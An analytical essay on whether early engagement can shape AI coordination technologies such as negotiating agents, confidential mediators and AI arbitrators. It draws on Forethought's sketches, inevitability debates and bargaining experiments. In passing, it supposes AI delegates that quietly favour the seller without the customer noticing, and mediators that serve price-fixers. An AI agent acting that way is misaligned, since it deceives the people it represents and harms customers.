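# Whether early engagement can shape the design of AI coordination technologies

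## What AI coordination technologies are and what early engagement is claimed to change

AI coordination technologies are AI systems that help people, organisations or states find, make, monitor or enforce agreements. Examples include software agents that bargain over a price, AI mediators, automated arbitrators, and systems that check whether a party is keeping its word without revealing its secrets to the other side. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar, argues that the development of such systems is close to inevitable, and that people who engage early can still influence how it goes. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, which dates it to 5 April 2026.

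### A bargain between two firms

Suppose a firm wants to buy travel packages for its staff from a travel company. The buyer will pay up to $1,000 a package. The seller lists the package at $1,050 but would accept $910. Both would gain from a deal, but whichever side reveals its limit first can expect a worse price. So each firm uses an AI delegate, an AI agent that acts on behalf of one party. The delegates submit the firms' limits to a neutral mediator, a system that takes information from all parties, keeps each party's information from the others, and proposes a deal.

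The figures come from the IT services company Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), which describes a demonstration with a private consumer as the buyer. The mediator is a short program with a fixed rule. It sets U to the lower of the buyer's ceiling and the list price, here $1,000. If the seller's floor S is above U, there is no agreement. Otherwise the program picks the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (U − p)(p − S). This is the equal-weight case of the Nash bargaining solution, and it puts the price halfway between the limits, at (U + S)/2. The package sells for $955, and each side does $45 better than its limit.

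The buyer could do better still by lying. Declaring a ceiling of $940 lowers the price to $925, but declaring $900 makes the deal collapse, although $90 of joint gain was available. Better formulas can reduce this problem but not remove it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation might be higher, no voluntary and unsubsidised bargaining rule can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. Forethought accepts that misrepresentation will sometimes benefit a party, and hopes for set-ups in which it rarely does, or in which the parties cannot easily tell when it would.

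Contracts between firms also cover delivery, cancellation and liability, which are harder to settle than price. A mediator that knows both sides' priorities can look for trade-offs among these terms, and some evidence suggests that language models are good at this. In the experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), the AI mediator suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did. Sellers also scored more points with the AI mediator in disputes that left a lot of room for joint gain, though that effect only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = .04).

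### Six technologies and two supporting ones

Automated negotiation of this kind is one of six technologies that Forethought sketches. Most of the others would also be useful at some stage of the same contract.

The two firms first have to find each other. Matchmaking software (Forethought calls it background networking) would build a private profile of what each participant wants and can offer, search a registry of such profiles, and reveal only enough for both sides to judge whether to talk. The buying firm's staff then have to agree on what they want. A facilitation system would interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, circulate a proposal, and revise it in response to complaints. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports two controlled studies of a related step, in which an AI talks privately with each party before a negotiation starts.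 In a conflict between roommates, participants' short-term self-reports of how well the AI had prepared them were broadly comparable to the results for professional human mediators. This is encouraging about cost, but it is thin evidence about whether the parties later reach better agreements.

If the packages are worse than promised, the contract's arbitration clause would send the dispute to an AI adjudicator. The adjudicator would already have an interpretation of the terms, confirmed by both parties at signing. It would collect documents and logs, take evidence from each party privately, give reasons for its decision, and perhaps release money held in escrow. A party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and could eventually go to court.

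Confidential verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without revealing its secrets to the others. If the buyer insists on hotels that pay legal wages, the two firms could jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would examine the seller's records, report its conclusions and how good its access was, and then delete the data. The difficulty is that both firms must trust the auditor. The forum post *LLMs as trusted mediators* considers a harder case, in which rival AI laboratories want to explore joint safety measures but none will disclose how advanced its systems are. It proposes encrypted submissions and attestation, a cryptographic proof that the correct code is running in the correct environment, so that the parties rely on hardware and code instead of a person's discretion. Forethought thinks high-stakes negotiation needs a level of security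 that nobody can supply today.

Structured transparency for democratic oversight applies a similar tool to public institutions. An AI system in a sealed environment compares an institution's internal records with its public statements and reports mismatches to an oversight body without sharing the records. Forethought cites the British Post Office's Horizon IT system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as an example of what this might have caught.

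Two further technologies support the six. One is the delegate, together with methods for finding out what its user wants. The other, "charter tech", analyses governance rules. A program reads a company charter, a voting procedure or a treaty, forecasts how people will behave under it, looks for ways they could abuse it and suggests safer wording.

The boundaries of the category are loose. Forethought's overview *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) lists only facilitation, negotiation and matchmaking as coordination tech, and puts arbitration, verification and transparency under "assurance and privacy". The boundaries matter because a claim that holds for negotiating agents may not hold for confidential auditors.

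### The claim

A mediator that keeps secrets can help a buyer and a seller close a fair deal, but it would work equally well for two sellers who want to fix prices against the buyer. Forethought treats this potential for both good and bad uses, known as dual use, as a serious challenge for all AI coordination technologies, especially the confidential tools.

Part of the reply is that these technologies will be so useful that their development at some point is "close to inevitable." On this view, people who engage early can have a bigger impact on which versions developers build, how seriously those developers take the downsides by default, and how soon the technologies are broadly deployed.

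Parts of the wording are weaker than they first appear. "At some point" sets no date. "Bigger" presumably means bigger than the effect of later effort, but doesn't specify how large either effect is. "Broad" deployment depends on who gets the tools as well as when, since Forethought expects the expensive ones to favour wealthy users by default. Early engagement can mean research, building, funding, standard-setting or rule-making, as long as it happens before one design dominates.

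The effect of an early effort depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. In Forethought's counterfactual, the technology arrives anyway, but with less thought about the risks and less broad deployment. Suppose a foundation funds an arbitration tool with a right of appeal to a human, and it launches in 2027. If a company would have launched the same tool in 2028, the foundation has made it available a year earlier. If the company would have launched a tool without appeals, but now includes them because customers have come to expect them, the foundation has had a much larger effect. An effort loses its effect through displacement when the market would have done the same work or soon overtakes it.

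Forethought recommends speeding up only the defence-favoured designs in this category, meaning versions chosen because they help people resist abuse more than they help abusers. This is a form of differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and it follows a case Forethought made in March 2025 for accelerating selected AI applications. Forethought expects that accelerating some versions is beneficial on balance, but says it is not yet confident which ones. It also says that it has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else and that the balance of harms and benefits is an open question. Readers should weigh the claim knowing that one of Forethought's stated aims for the series is to encourage builders.

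### Four premises

Forethought does not set the argument out step by step. For it to justify anyone's time or money, it seems that four things have to be true:

1. The technology comes anyway, whether or not the person deciding takes part.
2. Its design is not fixed. Workable versions differ on some features (call these design choices), and neither engineering nor demand has settled them.
3. Early effort moves the design more than the same effort would move it later.
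4. The effort does not add more harm than it prevents.

These are not independent, and the first two are in tension. The demand that makes the technology nearly certain to be built may also determine its design. If travel companies will pay for negotiating agents regardless, they may well pay for ones that favour travel companies. The argument therefore requires buyers who want the product enough to guarantee that it gets built but don't care about at least some of its features.

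Such features already exist. In Cognizant's demonstration, no money moves until the buyer separately approves the offer. Forethought's delegate also brings a proposal back to its user. In the bargaining game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AI delegates with AI advisers and coaches, a user who calls on the delegate can read its reasons but cannot veto or change what it does. Engineers can evidently build delegates with or without a step for user approval, but these examples don't show whether customers and competition will leave that choice open.

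If someone else would build a mediator that suits price-fixers anyway, a careful builder who enters the field adds little to the danger. That defence fails for technology that would not otherwise be built. Forethought expects commercial incentives to drive the development of facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking tools, but thinks that confidential verification and structured transparency may need philanthropic or government money. The defence is therefore weakest for the tools on which a funder's grant would make the most difference. Getting tools into wide use sooner, one of the three effects Forethought hopes for, is a benefit only if the version in question does more good than harm.

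### The Collingridge dilemma

Early effort is claimed to change a design more than late effort, but it faces a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.

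Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, anyone could have easily changed the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are easy to see, but the car is very hard to change. One reason is that technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it. The eventual result is lock-in, in which changing a widely used design costs more than users or makers will pay.

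The same could happen with a neutral mediator, whose developer has to decide whether it should keep a record that a competition authority can later open. A developer starting now could easily build it either way, but nobody knows how often firms would abuse a mediator without records, or how many honest firms would avoid one that kept them. Some years of use might answer both questions, but by then contracts and rival products could well depend on whichever version had become standard.

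So early effort could strongly influence the design and still push it the wrong way. Collingridge's response was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work, including his advice on keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment.

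Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money. If early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge maintains, nobody can say how much to spend on this, or whether the mistakes would be serious enough to justify the expense. Croy would reject the claim of near-total ignorance because, he argues, predictability is a matter of degree. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of any car in 1908. Where knowledge is scarce, he would pursue a varied set of options and make sure that some of them are easy to reverse.

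AI coordination technologies use new engineering to do old jobs. From long experience with brokers, arbitrators, auditors and cartels, we know some of the ways a confidential go-between can go wrong. We know much less about what happens when bargaining takes almost no time or money and millions of agents do it. Anyone trying to shape these technologies now therefore seems to be acting on partial knowledge, which is a reason to work on keeping designs changeable as well as on picking the best one.

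### Who can engage early

Builders have the most direct influence on a design because they set its defaults, such as Cognizant's separate approval step. Funders can pay for work that no customer has asked for yet. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funded short exploratory projects to help shape the Scaling Trust programme. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of these projects, on whether AI agents that do not trust each other can design, negotiate and keep to their own rules of interaction.

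Standards bodies, and companies whose protocols become standards in practice, decide how agents from different makers communicate. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, described in Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), is designed for such communication. No clear legal or policy framework yet governs agents that negotiate and transact for people, according to *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo.

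AI developers are in an unusual position because they supply the models that other companies build products on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an internal marketplace called Project Deal, where 69 agents each acted for one employee. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, with no human help during the bargaining. Exame reports that agents running on the more capable of two Claude models closed about two more deals each on average, and that the employees did not always notice the difference.

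Anthropic is now asking lawyers how such agents should behave, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, which relays a *Financial Times* report based on two unnamed sources. The questions include how hard an agent should push, when it should check with its user and how far it should trust other agents. One option is a document, signed by the user, that sets what the agent may and may not do. Anthropic declined to comment.

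## Judging whether the technology would be built anyway

A foundation that pays for an AI arbitrator should know whether someone else would have built one. Forethought's answer, for coordination technologies as a group, is that their development is close to inevitable. That word can cover four different claims. For the arbitrator, they are:

- Somebody will build one that works.
- It will arrive by a certain date, or soon after the necessary parts exist.
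- It will have certain features, such as secret hearings or no appeal to a human.
- It will spread beyond a few large companies.

### Existence, timing, design and spread

A technology can exist for centuries without spreading. Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs used the wheel in children's toys but not for transport. He also cites an analogue computer that Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD, so a Greek's prediction that more such machines would be built would have taken well over a thousand years to come true.

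Knowing that a technology would be built anyway does not settle its design. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses the independent development of writing in several civilisations to show that societies with similar problems end up with similar technologies. The example does show this for the function of writing, but the materials differed. Mesopotamians pressed their signs into clay, Egyptians used papyrus, the Chinese used strips of bamboo, and Mesoamericans made paper from bark.

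Forethought asserts only that the technologies will exist. Its advice to engage early also depends on their design and spread still being unsettled, and evidence that they will exist cannot establish this.

### The case for inevitability

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours why a technology might arrive regardless of what most people want. He drew on his earlier academic work on technological determinism, a family of views that emphasise how far technology follows its own course and shapes society.

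In the theory Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, a new technology gives every group an option, which most of them may ignore. But once one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. In the long run, the ways of life that use the technology are the ones that survive. Rivals often see this coming and adopt the technology before anyone defeats them, so a historian who studies a single decision may find no trace of the competitive pressure.

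Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa regime, which ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the gunmakers and paid them to stop making guns. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon to demand trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, and Dafoe concedes that few cases are as clean as this one. The case also gives some support to both sides, because Japan could not refuse forever but held out for some two centuries, which would be a long enough delay for anyone worried about AI mediators.

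*Technological Change and the International System* provides broader evidence from states' adoption of technology over the past two hundred years, and concludes that governments speed up adoption because they fear attack or coercion by other states. According to PoliSciData's summary, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more widely among states, and changes in the spread of power came before changes in adoption. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but the result concerns the speed of adoption, and states mostly adopt technology already invented abroad. It leaves open whether competition also determines which version of a technology prevails.

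The mechanism fits some coordination technologies better than others. A company whose AI agents can bargain with thousands of suppliers at almost no cost has an advantage over a rival that uses human negotiators. A government department gains no such advantage by letting an AI system compare its records with its press releases, and any discrepancies may well embarrass it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) offers a more abstract argument, the technological completion conjecture, which he also proposed in other works. The reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not cease. The conjecture resembles Forethought's claim but gives it limited support, because it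 sets no date and concerns capabilities, which more than one technology can provide. For example, arbitrators with and without a right of appeal could both settle a contract dispute in an hour for a few dollars.

### Inventions that several people made

Defenders of inevitability cite simultaneous discovery as evidence about timing. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that inventors combine what their culture already knows, so once the parts are available, several people are likely to put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need a special explanation.

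Barnett and colleagues add several cases. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. A more recent case is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

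These cases are good evidence that whether an invention happens rarely depends much on a single inventor. If Hall had gone into law, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But a list of multiple discoveries cannot show that every feasible invention arrives, because it leaves out any that nobody made. Such lists also tend to count two inventions as one if they do the same job, which hides the design differences that matter here.

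The pattern seems to hold for negotiating agents. The main parts (language models, payment systems, standard contracts) are all available, and Cognizant and Anthropic have each demonstrated agents that strike deals. Such agents would very likely be built even if either company, or any one foundation, withdrew now.

In an essay on the site of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, Barnett and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that present choices will make little difference to which technologies people develop, in what order, or even how. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from the valley floor. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. For example, two chemists found the same process for making aluminium in the same year, but we can infer little from that about whether AI arbitrators will allow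 appeals.

### Technologies that people left alone

People also pass up valuable technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, collects examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Each example must involve an actor who could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger. They cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

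AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists has held back research that might have made governments more willing to pursue geoengineering. If people can forgo that much value, a large market for AI mediators doesn't by itself prove that someone will build them.

However, the three cases differ from negotiating agents in important ways. The benefits of a cooler planet are shared, so a country that declines to pay for geoengineering does not give a rival an exclusive advantage. Nuclear power has substitutes, as Barnett and colleagues observe, so a country without it can burn coal or gas. Challenge trials need approval from ethics committees and regulators, so a small number of people can stop them. A company, by contrast, can run a negotiating agent without anyone's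 permission, and it keeps much of the gain.

Encryption is a closer comparison, because it is software, its users benefit directly, and confidential mediators will depend on it. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers. Barnett and colleagues report that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. To the best counterexample to their view, human cloning, they reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. By this point in their essay they accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they think people cannot altogether forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

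Drago objects that this claim can't be refuted, because if a technology goes undeveloped, Barnett and colleagues can reply that its advantages were not decisive. The objection is fair to the essay as written, but the claim can be made testable. Anyone who thinks AI arbitrators are inevitable can state in advance who will gain from them, how much and by when. If those gains are large and nobody has built a usable arbitrator some years after the parts became available, the prediction has failed.

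Drago's best example, renewable energy, concerns timing. Wind and solar power took a long time to become competitive with fossil fuels, and governments and investors supported them with subsidies and capital until they did. A foundation might similarly support a confidential auditor while no customer will pay for it. It is uncertain how many years sooner a technology succeeds with such support. In an interview with Dafoe, Rob Wiblin offered five or ten years as the moderate estimate of how much earlier electric cars could have succeeded.

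In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace applied this sort of evidence to AI itself. She argued that people often forgo or slow down technologies with large apparent rewards, so slowing AI is more realistic than many in the field assume. She also doubted that AI developers are in an ordinary race, since a developer whose own system might destroy it has less reason to hurry. The argument about races hardly applies to negotiating agents, because a company that uses one to collude gets the profits while its customers bear the harm.

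In 2026, AI laboratories paused some training and shelved some releases. Such pauses give rivals time and may reduce sales, so they count against the view that competition leaves companies no choice at all. They are much weaker evidence against inevitability in Forethought's sense, because a pause delays a technology and would affect whether it is ever built only if the pause became permanent and the laboratory's rivals stopped too. Coordination tools also don't have to wait for the next model. Anthropic's employees traded through agents running on Claude models the company already had, and other firms can build arbitrators on models already on sale. The pauses are therefore weak evidence either way about whether arbitrators will be built.

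Forethought claims that the technology would be built anyway. On balance, the evidence supports this for tools that give a paying user an advantage over competitors, but it is weak for tools that mainly benefit the public.

### Whether competition also fixes the design

If negotiating agents are inevitable because companies that use them outcompete companies that don't, then companies whose agents exploit every weakness may also outcompete companies whose agents are candid or stop to ask permission. Competition would then determine the agents' features as well as whether they are built, and early engagement would do little except bring the launch forward.

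Electricity in Britain is an earlier example. Dafoe, citing the historian Thomas Hughes, told 80,000 Hours that Britain began with small local power stations, which arguably suited its ideas about local democracy. This political preference held for a good while, but the country moved to a national grid once the costs of local generation became excessive. Dafoe added that a crisis of conflict often drives such changes.

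The encryption case is more worrying for anyone who wants to design a mediator. American officials were willing to allow strong encryption if they had a way in, and they promoted a device that gave them one, the Clipper Chip. Users ended up with encryption that had no such access. If a competition authority wanted AI mediators to keep records it could open, firms that value secrecy, including honest ones, would have the same motive to choose a product that didn't keep such records.

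Dafoe himself suspects that people exaggerate how much early choices matter. He thinks a technology's costs and benefits often made the path it took the likely one anyway. He also thinks it is hard to find two viable technological paths. Knowing even the next viable step is worth a lot of money, so claims to see two deserve some scepticism.

The main opposition comes from sociologists and historians who study the social shaping of technology. They look at how people developed a particular device and find rival visions, dead ends and arguments about what the device is for. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle (1984) is the classic example. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while women and older riders found it dangerous. For a time, these groups disagreed about what a good bicycle was because they wanted it to solve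 different problems.

In their account, the makers of the air-filled tyre presented it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it. Then bicycles with air tyres started winning races, and the objections faded. Social groups had decided which problems bicycle makers should work on, but competition did much to settle whether the air tyre was accepted. The study therefore refutes the idea that engineering alone determines a design, but it doesn't show that any design a group prefers can survive.

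Dafoe thinks scholars on both sides can be right because they work at different scales. Those who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom explain the ripples by wind or thrown stones while another notices that the sea is high when the Moon is overhead. The design of AI arbitrators over the next five or ten years is closer to the scale of individual decisions. That is encouraging for Forethought, though software markets can settle much faster than a civilisation modernises.

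### Strong selection for function, weak selection on features

Forethought's argument can hold if competition strongly favours having a negotiating agent but only weakly favours one version of a particular feature over another.

Suppose 90% of firms use agents that ask a person to approve each deal, and 10% use agents that close deals alone. If the second group grows faster than the first by a rate s per year, the ratio of the second to the first grows by a factor of e^(st) in t years. For the shares to swap, this ratio must go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, which takes (ln 81)/s years, or about 4.4/s. If dropping the approval step gives a growth advantage of 50% a year (s = 0.5), the swap takes about nine years. If the advantage is only 2%, it takes about 220 years.

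The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out increasing returns, where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it and an early lead can outweigh a small disadvantage. It also holds s constant, though in practice the disadvantage of an approval step could grow a lot. Waiting an hour for a manager matters little in a three-week negotiation, but it may lose the deal if the other side's agents can finish in ten seconds and take the offer elsewhere.

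Selection on a feature is likely to be weak if the feature is easy to provide. A language model, for example, can write an explanation of an arbitrator's decision in seconds. Selection is also likely to be weak if buyers want different things, so that several versions sell, as with early bicycles. The same is true if the law requires every seller to include the feature, because those who comply are then at no disadvantage, provided that customers can't easily turn to sellers outside the law's reach.

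Selection can also be weak because buyers cannot see the difference between products, which is less reassuring. In Anthropic's marketplace, employees did not always notice whether they had the more capable agent. A builder could take advantage of this to add a protection that customers would not have paid for, but another could supply agents that quietly favour the seller, and customers would be just as slow to complain.

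These questions have to be settled separately for each feature of a coordination technology. An arbitrator's written reasons might easily survive competition while a mediator's records for the authorities do not, even if the same company sells both. Forethought's claim that early engagement can affect which versions developers build therefore needs support for each feature. The technology's usefulness, which Forethought cites as evidence that it is inevitable, doesn't provide that support.

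### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer who has doubts about a secret mediator may reason that a competitor will build it anyway. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about full automation, which they say readers can either hasten or wait for others to start. Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism," after the doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, and objects that it leaves people blameless for what they build.

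The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist considers taking a job in chemical and biological warfare on the grounds that somebody else will take it if he refuses. Glover took such reasoning seriously but thought people who use it often overlook side effects. For example, refusing may encourage colleagues to refuse, and accepting may make the work look respectable.

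He was harsher on the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits meet a hundred villagers who each have a plate of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all end up with no lunch. Price-fixing could work similarly. If a hundred firms each adopt a mediator that makes prices very slightly less competitive, customers may lose a good deal even though no single firm's decision makes a visible difference.

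The excuse that "someone else would have built it" works completely only if the other builder would have produced the same design at the same time and sold it as widely. Suppose that in 2027 a company launches a mediator that price-fixers find useful, and a competitor would have launched an equivalent in 2029. The company is answerable for two extra years of price-fixing. If the competitor's version would have kept records for the authorities, the company may be answerable for much more. Its launch could also draw in competitors who had been unsure that a market existed.

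If somebody else would have built the same tool at the same time, a careful builder causes no extra harm but also deserves no credit for the benefits. Forethought's argument requires that the harms would come anyway and that some of the benefits depend on early effort. Both can be true only if early effort changes the tool's timing, design or spread, so a funder should ask each applicant which of these the grant would change.

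Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours an example of how small the change might be. Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method proved commercially valuable because customers want assistants that do as they ask. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived about two years later, once there was commercial demand for it. He still considers safety research a very good bet, and recommends looking for work that commercial demand would not produce in time.

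The two-year figure is a guess, and the benefit of having the tool two years sooner depends on what happens in that time. If rival AI laboratories need confidential verification to agree on safety measures in 2028, a tool that the market delivers in 2030 would be too late for that agreement, even if it was certain to be built eventually.

### When predictions of inevitability come true by themselves

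Saying that a technology is inevitable may also help bring it about. If two arbitration firms each expect the other to automate within a year, both have a reason to automate now, even if neither wants to. Customers stop asking for alternatives, and officials may decide a rule would be pointless.

Dotson (2015) describes the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism as well recognised, and studies how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston says the current version of the argument is that people can learn to use AI or be left out of the future, which he considers misleading. Drago suspects Mechanize has a practical motive, since the field is short of talented people and the company is recruiting. Its essay ends with an advertisement for software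 engineers.

Drago adds that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything about it. But someone can consistently believe that a thing will happen eventually and work to make it happen sooner, as Barnett and colleagues want to do with automation. Forethought could similarly argue that AI mediators are coming and that people should work to influence which kind gets built.

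Dafoe replies to the critics that people who want to influence history need an accurate picture of what is possible. Otherwise they will waste effort on changes that the system will cancel out, when they could have worked on changes that last. He is surely right that a campaign to keep companies from ever using negotiating agents would be a poor use of a foundation's money. But following his advice requires knowing where the pressure to adopt a technology comes from. Companies will want cheaper negotiations whatever anyone predicts, so a forecast that they will buy negotiating agents does little to cause the purchases. A race between two governments to equip their diplomats with AI delegates could depend almost entirely on what each believes about the other, and in that case confident talk of inevitability does harm.

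### Checking the claim for a particular tool

A builder, funder or official can ask four questions to get a reasonable idea of whether a tool would be built anyway, and roughly when. The answers are little help in predicting its design, which requires separate evidence.

1. Are independent teams building it? Teams that rely on the same grant or the same company's goodwill count as one. If the applicant for a grant is the only serious builder, the tool may well not arrive without the money.
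2. Will customers pay the full cost? Repeat purchases are better evidence than free pilots. It also matters whether the buyer gets the benefit, since few institutions will pay for closer scrutiny of themselves.
3. Is the cost falling for reasons unrelated to the proposed effort? Better general-purpose models make arbitration cheaper whether or not anyone cares about arbitration. A part that only this tool needs, such as specially secured hardware for an auditor, may stay expensive until someone pays to develop it.
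4. Who could block it, and would they want to? Courts could refuse to enforce an AI arbitrator's decisions, and a security ministry could refuse to admit an AI inspector. A block in one country may only move development abroad, so the question has to cover every place where a capable builder could work.

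## Forecasting which tools arrive first and who gets them

Knowing that somebody will build a tool leaves open when people will rely on it, and which people. A foundation deciding whether to pay for an AI arbitrator needs at least a rough forecast of both. It can make one in five steps:

1. Define arrival as an event that an outsider could check.
2. Find out whether present models can do the task, including when one of the parties tries to cheat.
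3. Identify who will pay once the pilot is over.
4. List the blockers that a better model would not remove, such as distrust, law and weak security.
5. Estimate the lag between first use and wide use.

Whether a tool has arrived can depend heavily on how arrival is defined. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). If arrival requires a binding award rather than just a launch, the tool had still not arrived four months later. This stricter definition is more useful to a funder because a tool has no effect until people use it.

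The lag is the hardest part to estimate. Delays that run one after another add up, but when delays run side by side, only the longest counts. Suppose a tool needs a year of security work before anyone can sell it, then a court ruling that takes three years and new contract clauses that take two. The ruling and the clauses can proceed together, so wide use is four years away instead of six.

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a perspective piece from Microsoft Research, argues that institutions now delay markets of AI agents more than the models do. It lists four constraints: people cannot yet hold agents to account, companies' data is hard for agents to read, office procedures assume a human at every stage, and managers find it safer to improve an old process than to replace it. The paper compares this to the adoption of electric motors. Factory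 owners who replaced steam engines with motors gained little at first, and productivity surged only after they rearranged the factories.

The piece argues for this view without measuring any of the delays, so it can't be used to estimate how many years they will last. It does give a reason to expect that forecasts based on model capability alone will be too early. Rothschild and colleagues also think the wait can end suddenly, because once one entrant shows that a rebuilt process works, its competitors have to follow. Slow adoption in the first two years is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay slow over the next five.

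### Facilitation

The best-known experiments on AI facilitation used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine and involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported them in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). Each member of a small group wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that might win the group's support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

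Members preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. This was a fairly easy test for the system, though, because the mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had picked at random. The outcome also had no practical consequences for members, so they had little reason to bluff or hold out for a better deal.

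The system ran on a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. Current models are far more capable, so drafting ability seems unlikely to still hold facilitation back. Forethought sees two other difficulties. The process has to be more pleasant and efficient than the non-AI alternatives, and it has to withstand participants who lie or give the system hidden instructions.

Local government has already used AI for a simpler version of the job. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held a month-long online consultation about the area's future, in which nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas and voted on each other's. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used language models to sort and summarise what they wrote. The group was far larger than the 300 people in Forethought's sketch, but the residents were giving advice and did not have to agree on anything.

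Whoever calls a meeting usually pays for its facilitation. A manager may gladly pay for a summary of what 200 employees think, but be much less keen on a process that commits the company to whatever they agree on. AI preparation and summaries will therefore probably become ordinary within a year or two, while AI-run processes that produce binding group decisions will probably take considerably longer and depend on who is willing to give up control.

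### Negotiation

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran the largest public test of negotiating agents, a competition with 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. Each entrant wrote instructions for an agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so differences in results came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. The price negotiation had a fixed amount to divide, while the other two let both sides gain by trading concessions on different issues.

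The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance, and checked a subset of the scores by hand. Warm agents reached agreement significantly more often, which gave them better results overall in the tenancy and job negotiations. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant ones earned more. The agent with the best combined results prepared at length before it spoke, working out its priorities, its walk-away point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it kept.

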